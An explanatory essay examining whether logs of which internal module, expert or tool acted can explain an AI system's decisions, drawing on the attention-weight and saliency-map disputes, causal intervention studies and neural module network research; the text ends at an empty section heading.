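# Does logging which internal module acted explain an AI system's decision?

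## What a module log records and what an explanation has to add

Many AI systems consist of separable parts, or modules, only some of which act at any one time. A selector, which may be a hand-written rule or a trained neural network, picks a module to act on the current input, and that module produces an output, such as a word, a movement or a search query. A module log records which module was active at each step. The log is easy to keep, and people can use it to explain the system's behavior by pointing to the module that was active. How well this explains the behavior depends on facts that the log usually does not contain.

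Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small network called the router picks a few experts to process each token (a word or piece of a word). If a user asks for the capital of France, a log of the run might show that experts 12 and 40 in the ninth layer processed the word "capital".

A policy is a rule for turning situations into actions. A game-playing agent may have a high-level policy that chooses among low-level ones, such as "fetch the key" and "climb the ladder". Its log might show 40 moves of fetching the key, then 15 of climbing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classes hierarchical policies of this sort as "inherently understandable", but notes that researchers first developed them to improve performance. Of the 20 works in that group, 12 focus on interpretability.

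Tool-using assistants are probably the most familiar example of this pattern. A user asks whether to take an umbrella, and the assistant queries a weather service and writes a reply. The log records the tool's name, the query and the forecast returned.

### The case for the log

A module log records which modules acted during the run itself, while an account pieced together afterwards can get them wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, used a mixture-of-experts model to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then fed the same text through the same model on a different software engine. About 10% of the routers picked different experts the second time, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The two engines can add numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences,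 and these are enough to swap two experts that are nearly tied. A log recomputed this way would have at least one wrong entry for almost every token.

Ma and colleagues instead recorded the choices during the original run and replayed them, with a 3.45% slowdown. Their aim was stable training rather than explanation, but the result is a strong argument for run-time logging. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a production system for training language models, includes the same technique. It also stores each agent episode as a sequence of messages, tool calls and replies from the environment.

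Accident investigators can use such records. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a robot's equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, covering sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes the recorder as a way to discover why and how a robot caused an accident, and therefore as essential to establishing responsibility.

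There is also evidence that ordinary people understand a robot better when they can see which module is active. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested this with the R5, a small tracked robot with six hand-written modules, including "Emergency Avoid", "Detect Human" and "Roam". Forty-five people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them saw a version with a display that highlighted each module as it became active. The viewers then described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know which version each person had seen marked the answers out of 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. A second experiment, in which 55 adults watched the robot in person at a science centre in Bristol, also found a significant improvement. *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers) reports a comparable gain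 from a robot that spoke its selected behaviour aloud.

This is about as favourable a setting as a module log could have. Engineers wrote the modules by hand and named them after what the code was for. The researcher also scored the answers against those same modules, so the display nearly gave viewers the answers. People who saw it knew better what the robot was doing, but the questionnaire did not cover whether they could have predicted its behaviour in an unfamiliar room or with one module switched off.

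### Accurate records and faithful explanations

An exact log can still support a wrong explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, the paper describes a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce a rationale for a model's decision. The rationale may sound right, but nothing guarantees that it is related to the model's computation.

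The log entry "avoid obstacle" accurately records which module acted. A reader who turns it into "the robot turned because something was in its way" adds claims about what the module responds to and what would have happened otherwise. Those claims need their own evidence.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of human explanations, including learning a better model for future decisions, checking and correcting a model, assigning blame to a component, and persuasion. An explanation meant to persuade only has to be plausible. But a false explanation harms people who act on it, such as a warehouse manager who wants to know how a robot will behave on a new floor plan, an engineer looking for a fault, or an insurer working out who should pay.

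### One log entry, three robots

Suppose a delivery robot has two modules, "avoid obstacle" and "go to goal", and a selector that picks one of them several times a second. At one moment there is a box ahead, the log shows "avoid obstacle", and the robot steers 20 degrees to the right. At least three different robots could have produced that entry.

| Robot | Log entry | "Go to goal", box still there | "Avoid obstacle", box removed |
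|---|---|---|---|
| The modules agree | avoid obstacle, 20° | 20° | 0° |
| The choice matters | avoid obstacle, 20° | 0° | 0° |
| The name is wrong | avoid obstacle, 20° | 0° | 20° |

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation shows why the two right-hand columns matter. On this account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C; a randomised experiment is the standard example. To explain why E took the value it did, one needs a generalisation E = f(C), the actual value of C, and an account of how E would have differed under other values of C, which answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

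The robot's steering angle A depends on the active module M and the surroundings x, so A = f(M, x). The log gives one value of this function, f(avoid obstacle, box) = 20. An explanation also needs the steering angles for cases that did not occur, above all f(go to goal, box) and f(avoid obstacle, no box).

When the robot's modules agree, perhaps because the goal also lies to the right, the selector's choice makes no difference to the steering. The Encyclopedia's example of an irrelevant factor is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. A defender of the log could fairly reply that the "avoid obstacle" module still computed the command that reached the wheels. Philosophers call this pre-emption. If Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock arrives, Billy's rock broke the bottle, even though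 Suzy's would have broken it otherwise. So the log correctly records which module produced the turn, but it doesn't show that switching that module off would prevent the next one.

The log is most useful when the choice of module matters. "Go to goal" would have driven straight on, and "avoid obstacle" would have done the same if the box had not been there. A reader who takes the module's name at face value would correctly conclude that the system was avoiding the box.

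The same reader draws the wrong conclusion when the module is misnamed. This module turns the robot 20 degrees whatever is ahead, perhaps because of a bug, or because its training always included an obstacle. Its activity caused the turn, since "go to goal" would have driven straight on, but the box had no effect. An engineer who trusts the module's name will expect moving the box to prevent the turn, but the robot will turn anyway.

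### Why this rather than that

What counts as an explanation also depends on what the person asking expected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports research showing that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. They ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. Philosophers call Q the foil.

An explanation that works for one foil can fail for another. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a drought that explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. An invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not also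 invite him. Lipton concedes that this proposal is too simple as it stands, partly because real cases seldom differ in just one respect.

Even for the robot with the most informative log, the entry "avoid obstacle" is only a partial explanation. It explains why the robot steered 20 degrees rather than driving straight on, but not why it steered 20 degrees rather than 35, or right rather than left, if the same module would have been active in those cases too.

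### Four questions to ask of a log

The robot example and the two accounts of explanation lead to four questions:

1. Does the module do what its name says?
2. Would another module have led to a different action?
3. Why did the selector pick this one?
4. What inside it produced the action?

A module's name can be partly right. The R5's "Detect Human" module starts when a sensor registers heat that could come from a person, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal would also trigger it. Woodward uses "invariance" for the range of changes over which a generalisation continues to hold. Hooke's law, for example, describes a spring only until it is stretched too far. "This module detects humans" is also a generalisation that holds only within limits, and a user needs to know those limits.

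Whether another module would have acted differently depends on redundancy, meaning whether several modules could do the same work. Tests that remove experts from language models provide direct evidence about this.

The log often omits the selector's reasons. On the R5, these are easy to state. "Emergency Avoid" starts when infrared sensors at the corners detect light reflected from something nearby. In the language model that Ma and colleagues studied, a rounding error can determine which expert is chosen over another. A log that lists only the chosen experts doesn't show whether the choice was close.

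The R5's code also shows what happens inside its avoidance module, which makes it reverse a small distance and turn a fixed number of degrees towards whichever side seems less blocked. A trained network has no such lines to read. It is also unclear how much detail an explanation needs. Critics of Woodward argue that, on his interventionist account, the lowest-level explanation is always best because more detail answers more what-if questions. The philosopher Michael Strevens allows an explanation to treat a part as a black box, so long as everyone understands that it presupposes the part's behaviour and does not explain it. That seems the right way to read most module logs, and one might read claims that locate a function in a region of the brain the same way. The black box is acceptable when there is independent reason to think the part behaves as its label suggests.

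### Observation and intervention

A longer log will not, in general, settle these questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy whose first two levels are observation and intervention. Observation concerns P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has seen x, and intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x on purpose. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates the difference with a shop's sales records. They can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but they cannot by themselves show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would change their behaviour.

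Module logs have a version of this problem because the selector runs each module only on the inputs that call for it. Suppose that for a year "avoid obstacle" was active only when something was ahead, and the robot turned every time. The sound module and the misnamed one would leave identical records, since neither ever ran on a clear path. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that, in general, data at one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open. Partial knowledge of the mechanism can make those questions answerable, so a log plus readable source code is much more useful than a log alone.

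Engineers can also rerun the system and change something. Pearl's third level concerns what would have happened on one particular past occasion. In medicine, nobody can treat a patient and then go back and withhold the drug, but engineers can often do the equivalent with software. If the log includes the inputs, an engineer can feed them to "go to goal" and read off the angle. The rerun has to reproduce the original conditions, and the routing mismatches that Ma and colleagues found suggest that this takes care.

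Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a test of this kind on a language model. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with "Texas" became active inside the model before it answered "Austin", which gave the researchers only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. When they suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld caution that this result is limited because the features came from a substitute network that imitates the original. They argue more broadly that a description can correctly identify an internal state and still be wrong about what the state does. A module's name can likewise identify the right module but misdescribe what it does.

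Even interventions support only limited claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the refusals. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, identify a more basic mistake in work on mixture-of-experts models, where researchers have used statistics about which experts the router picks to decide which experts a model can do without.

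## The earlier dispute over attention weights and saliency maps

Researchers have had a similar dispute about attention weights and saliency maps. Both assign a number to each part of an input, such as a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph. Many papers presented the parts with the highest numbers as the reason for a neural network's output. From 2018 onwards, several groups tested whether those parts were the reason.

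### Attention weights in text classifiers

An attention mechanism lets a network give some words more weight than others. The network turns each word t into a list of numbers h_t, called a hidden state. It then computes a weight α_t for each word, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its output on the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. Highlighting the high-weight words in the text appears to show which words most influenced the output.

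*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a negative film review that a classifier scored at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. A heat map of the attention weights made the word "waste" look largely responsible, but another set of weights, which emphasized "was", gave the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006.

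They ran two kinds of test on ten datasets. One compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured how closely the word rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In their main model, which reads the text in both directions, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. The leave-one-out figures were slightly lower on the reviews and about the same on the posts.

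In a simpler model that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that τ was lower in the main model because its hidden state for "waste" can also contain information from the rest of the review. A high weight at that position would then apply to that information as well as to the word itself.

In the other test, an algorithm looked for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals for each text but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. It often found weights that were almost as different as they could be. One exception was a model that identified diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are probably enough to identify the disease. Moving attention away from those words changed the model's positive predictions.

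### What survived the reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns to compute its attention weights along with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The average film review in the dataset had 179 words and the output was a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings led to the same number.

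They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** If a network does just as well when every word has the same weight, its attention weights can't explain much. On one news dataset the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Retraining.** Training the same network from different random starting points shows how much attention varies anyway. On the diabetes notes it varied a lot for negative cases, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
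- **Transplanting.** They put the learned weights into a simpler network that sees one word at a time. On film reviews this network scored 0.905 with the transplanted weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible.

The adversary worked, though less dramatically than the text-by-text search. On film reviews it matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention weights. But the simpler network's score fell to 0.700 when it was given an adversary's weights. Scores dropped in this way on three of the four datasets, but not on the fourth, which covered types of anaemia.

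Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations between attention weights and other importance measures convincing, and they confirmed that alternative weights exist. But they refuted the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. The weights carry information about which words are useful, though a high weight on a word doesn't show that the prediction depended on it. Jain and Wallace's warning still holds for anyone who wants a faithful explanation rather than a plausible one.

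The equal-weights test would also be a good first check on a selector. If a system performs just as well when it picks modules at random, a log of its choices is unlikely to explain much about its success.

Both papers studied an older kind of network, but recent language models provide similar evidence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models instructed not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both, so someone reading the weights could not have told the failures from the successes.

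People still use attention weights to debug models, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes. This seems reasonable if they treat the weights as leads to investigate. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the dispute led researchers to change parts of the attention mechanism and observe the effect.

### Saliency maps and random networks

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the score S for a class, such as "bird", changes with pixel i. Other methods modify the gradient; guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

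A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the answers, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

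Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and its hybrid with GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result: the signs of its values were scrambled almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained network.

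Later work found problems with the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out that a method that outputs pure noise would get an excellent score, because its maps always differ. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. Guided backpropagation also clearly beat plain gradients on a different test, which blurs patches of the image and checks whether the prediction changes most where the map has high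 values.

So the randomisation tests are a poor way to rank methods, but they can still show that a particular map doesn't depend on what the network learned. The argument about lower layers is also weaker once those layers are randomised too, and Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in the guided backpropagation maps even then.

A module log would easily pass the weight test, because randomizing the router's weights changes which experts it picks. But passing is weak evidence that the log explains the decision, since even an exact log can mislead, as the one with the robot's misnamed module did.

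### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

Module logs usually describe systems that act over many steps, so the closest precedent is probably the use of saliency maps on game-playing agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

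They then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the saliency maps are bright around the tunnel. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the bright region did not follow it properly. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern.

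In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often marked the displayed score as no less important than the player's character. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero at intervals or replacing it with random numbers. The agent then earned less, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly identified the score as important to the agent, but they didn't help explain how the agent used it, because they looked much the same whether it played well or badly.

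Measurements did not support the last explanation, that the agent noticed enemies as they came close, although it had looked true to people watching the maps. There was no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

These experiments show that watching a record alongside the behaviour is a good way to come up with hypotheses but a bad way to confirm them. The same is true of watching a robot's module display. The experiments covered only one type of agent and two games, so they don't show that explanations reached this way are usually wrong.

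### A mathematical limit

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can't reliably answer a common kind of question. Their theorem covers methods that give each input feature a number and have two properties:

- A method is complete if the numbers add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
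- It is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

For example, suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income alone. An applicant who earns $50,000 scores 0.6, and the baseline, an income of zero, scores 0.2. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The applicant can't tell from this whether earning a little more would help, because the attribution would be 0.4 whether the score was rising or falling at $50,000.

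The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between any two rival descriptions of how a model responds to a feature near x, such as "rising" and "falling". In the worst case, the rule's accuracy rates for the two cases add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the region around x that the question is about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and attribution methods usually work well on them.

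This result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at two practical tasks, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and deciding whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Plain gradients, which the theory guarantees will work for small enough changes, did better on some simple tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

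The theorem doesn't apply to module logs because they aren't attributions of this kind, but the remedy does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant feature changed. An engineer could similarly rerun the delivery robot with its other module.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Interventions can also mislead when they measure something other than what an engineer needs to know. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines causal tracing, a method meant to find where a language model stores a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original internal state in a few layers at a time. If the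 probability recovers, those layers carried the information.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work better in the layers that tracing picks out. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and an editing method called ROME that changes the weights of one layer. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

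Those last figures are less striking because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

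Their suggested explanation is a form of redundancy in which information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may correctly locate a fact without showing where to change it. Similarly, a log might correctly identify the module that produced a fault when the easiest fix is in another module.

The reverse inference, that a behaviour is located in a component because editing that component changes it, is also weak. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

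Still, locating a mechanism can sometimes help researchers edit a model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to pick out the parts that extract a fact rather than those that look it up, and that edits aimed at the lookup are more robust. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested ways to reduce how often language-model agents need human correction. On a Qwen model, a local edit to 3.3 million parameters did almost as well as training 15 million across all layers, and it did less damage to the agent's habit of asking legitimate questions. The researchers found no general rule for when local editing works better.

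### The dispute in 2026

The dispute has since widened from particular methods to how researchers word their conclusions. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. A typical case, as in their refusal example, is calling a component "the" mechanism because changing it changes the behaviour, which shows that the change is sufficient but not that the component is necessary.

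The figure of one half depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, though some researchers may use them only out of habit. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's immature terminology rather than unreliable findings.

They also argue against the view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They say that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that methods often fail when the data change. Both sides have a point. A fault detector that works on the machines it will monitor is useful even if nobody knows why it works. The warehouse manager with a new floor plan has a harder problem, because success on the old floor may not carry over to the new one.

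### Scaling an input and skipping a computation

Attention weights differ from module logs in one important way. Standard attention gives every word a weight above zero, and the network computes every hidden state whatever its weight. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights but left the hidden states alone, so they combined the same hidden states in different proportions. A mixture-of-experts layer usually outputs Σ g_i E_i(x), where the sum covers only the chosen experts, E_i(x) is an expert's output and g_i is its routing weight. The other experts do not run, so choosing a different expert brings in a computation that did not happen the first time.

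Unlike an attention heat map, a module log can therefore support the claim that a particular module contributed nothing at a particular step. Jain and Wallace make a similar exception for "hard" attention, which passes on only a few selected inputs. Those inputs are responsible for the output by construction.

Some of the earlier criticism also applies to routing logs. Routing weights scale the outputs of the chosen experts much as attention weights scale words, so a large weight needn't mean a large effect. An expert's input already mixes information from many words, so the expert may be responding to something other than the logged token. An expert that was off for this token may have helped process an earlier one. And if the log shows that expert 12 ran and expert 7 did not, expert 7 might still have produced nearly the same output.

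## Neural module networks: when a part does not do what its name says

Neural module networks answer questions about images or text by assembling named modules into a short program. Their logs are unusually easy to read because each entry is a step such as "find" or "count". But many of these modules are themselves neural networks, unlike the R5 robot's hand-written modules, and what they learn in training may not match their names.

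Suppose the task is to decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a photograph. A parser, which acts as the selector, turns the sentence into this program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program runs from the inside out. `find[dogs]` should locate every dog, `filter[black]` should keep only the black ones, `count` should count each group, and `equal` should compare the two totals. In a typical version, an object detector first draws a few dozen boxes around things in the photograph. `find` then gives each box a probability of containing a dog, and `filter` uses those probabilities and the word "black" to produce new probabilities.

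*Neural Module Networks* (2015) introduced the design. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), the system learned to arrange the modules while training them, and each module kept the same parameters across questions. *Learning to Reason* (2017) used a neural network to predict the arrangement from the question. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly teach `find` to find anything. The hope is that a module used in many different arrangements will learn the one job it has in all of them.

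Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* that earlier work had mostly checked the outputs of a program's intermediate steps by looking at a few examples. Even so, it was natural to treat the program as an explanation, since it lists the reasoning steps and anyone can look at what each step produced.

### Checking each module's output

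Subramanian and colleagues call a network "module-wise faithful" if each module has learned its intended operation, which they judge by whether its outputs match what a person would expect. If the outputs don't match, a reader can't use the program to infer what happened at each step, so the program is not a faithful explanation.

For images, the researchers used NLVR2, a dataset in which a system has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. Experts drew the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. The researchers then scored the modules' choices using F1, which combines the share of chosen boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that were chosen. The highest attainable score was 0.89 rather than 1 because the object detector sometimes failed to propose a suitable box. They also gave the network the correct program for every sentence, so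 any failure came from the modules, not the parser.

| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting that merges overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words kept separate | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

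The network with the flexible counting module was almost as accurate as a comparable network without modules, which scored 71.7%. Someone looking only at its programs and accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that its modules were doing the wrong things. Even the best variant was only about halfway to the attainable score.

The size of the gap depends on the scoring method. When Subramanian and colleagues scored each use of a module separately, the least faithful network got 0.39 and the most faithful got 0.55. A low score can also mean that a module performs its named task badly rather than performing a different task. In the best variant, `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data. In either case, the name in the log is a poor guide to the module's output.

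The text experiment used 215 questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and measured how much probability each module gave to the correct parts of the passage. Lower scores are better. A network trained with some correct programs scored 11.2, and adding supervision for some of the modules' outputs improved this to 6.5.

### How work moves from one module to another

The flexible `count` module had access to each box's visual features as well as the probabilities from earlier modules. It could therefore identify the objects itself, so training put little pressure on `find` and `filter` to do so. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet `count` still produced the correct answer, three.

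The fix is to weaken the counting module. The simplest version adds up the probabilities, Σ p_i, so the total can only be right if the earlier modules work correctly. But it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add one nonexistent object to the total. The version in the last four rows of the table uses fewer than 300 parameters to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It recovered some of the lost accuracy without access to the visual features.

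A subtler problem is that information leaks between words, as Jain and Wallace suspected it did in their main text classifier. In the phrase "red car", the network's representation of "car" can also carry the information that the car is red. Consider `filter[red](find[car])`, applied to a photograph of a red car, a blue car and a red bus. The probabilities might look like this:

| Module | Red car | Blue car | Red bus |
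|---|---|---|---|
| `find[car]`, working as named | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `filter[red]`, working as named | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `find[car]`, with leakage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `filter[red]`, with leakage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both networks run the same program and correctly find one red car. But in the network with leakage, `find` has already selected the red car, and `filter` passes that result along. If an engineer deleted `filter[red]`, this network would still return only the red car, while the other would return both cars.

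For this photograph, a log that includes each module's outputs would reveal the problem, because it would show that `find[car]` missed the blue car. This is a good reason to record outputs as well as names. But the outputs reveal the problem only if the photograph contains a car of another colour.

Subramanian and colleagues found a case of leakage in which `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and these llamas weren't eating. When they blanked out every word except the ones meant for the module, `find[llamas]` selected the right boxes. Across the dataset, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%, probably because context is often useful.

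A module may also take on work its name doesn't describe because another module is missing. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the program should be `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`, in which `find` locates all the touchdowns and `find-max-num` picks the longest. Without a module for picking the maximum, `find[touchdown]` has to locate the longest one by itself. A text network without sorting and comparison modules had a faithfulness score of 8.4 (lower is better), compared with 6.5 for the network with supervised outputs and 11.2 for the full set of modules without that supervision. Missing modules were therefore not the biggest problem.

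A module that is too general causes a similar problem. Some of the text networks had a module called `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the passage. Its name is accurate, but knowing that it ran explains almost nothing, and the other modules get no training on the questions it handles. In networks trained without correct programs, removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the F1 score for answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

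### Supervising the modules' outputs

The most direct fix is to train modules on the tasks they are named for. For images, Subramanian and colleagues first trained `find` and `filter` on simple questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", with labels for the correct boxes. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy.

For text, simple rules produced approximate labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. With these labels, the F1 score for answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without labels also improved. For example, the score for `find`, where lower is better, fell from 13.7 to 7.6. This is probably because the other modules compensate less when one module works properly.

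The evidence is mixed on whether more faithful modules cope better with new combinations of steps. The researchers ran three such tests on images, including one with longer programs than any in training, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On text, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. So an engineer can't assume that a network with more faithful modules will be more reliable on unfamiliar questions.

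### Whether modules specialise unaided

In these networks, people decided in advance what each module was for. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested whether modules divide up the work sensibly when nobody assigns it. They created artificial tasks for which they knew the ideal division. In the simplest task, each example contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies which of R rules applies. The correct answer is y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, where the weights α_c and β_c depend on the rule. The modular networks had R modules, enough for one per rule.

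They trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds, with between 2 and 32 rules:

- a single network with no modules;
- a modular network that learned from all the data how much weight to give each module;
- a modular network that chose the weights using only the label c;
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The networks with assigned modules usually did best. Those that learned how to divide the rules among their modules beat the single network only slightly. They specialised more than chance would produce, but far from perfectly, and some modules went almost unused while others handled several rules. These problems got worse as the number of rules increased. Choosing the module from the label alone helped only a little.

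These networks could therefore have divided the rules perfectly among their modules, but ordinary training didn't produce that division. If one module handles two rules, a reader can't tell from a log of active modules which of the two the network applied. However, the tasks were very simple, and Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings. They suggest that extra training objectives might help.

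*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) used two training objectives to make modules specialize. One concentrates each input on a few modules, and the other encourages different inputs to use different modules. The resulting modules' activity correlated with input categories, and accuracy stayed close to normal. This makes a module log more informative about the input, but knowing that a module's activity correlates with pictures of dogs, for example, doesn't show what the module does with them.

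### Programs that call ready-made tools

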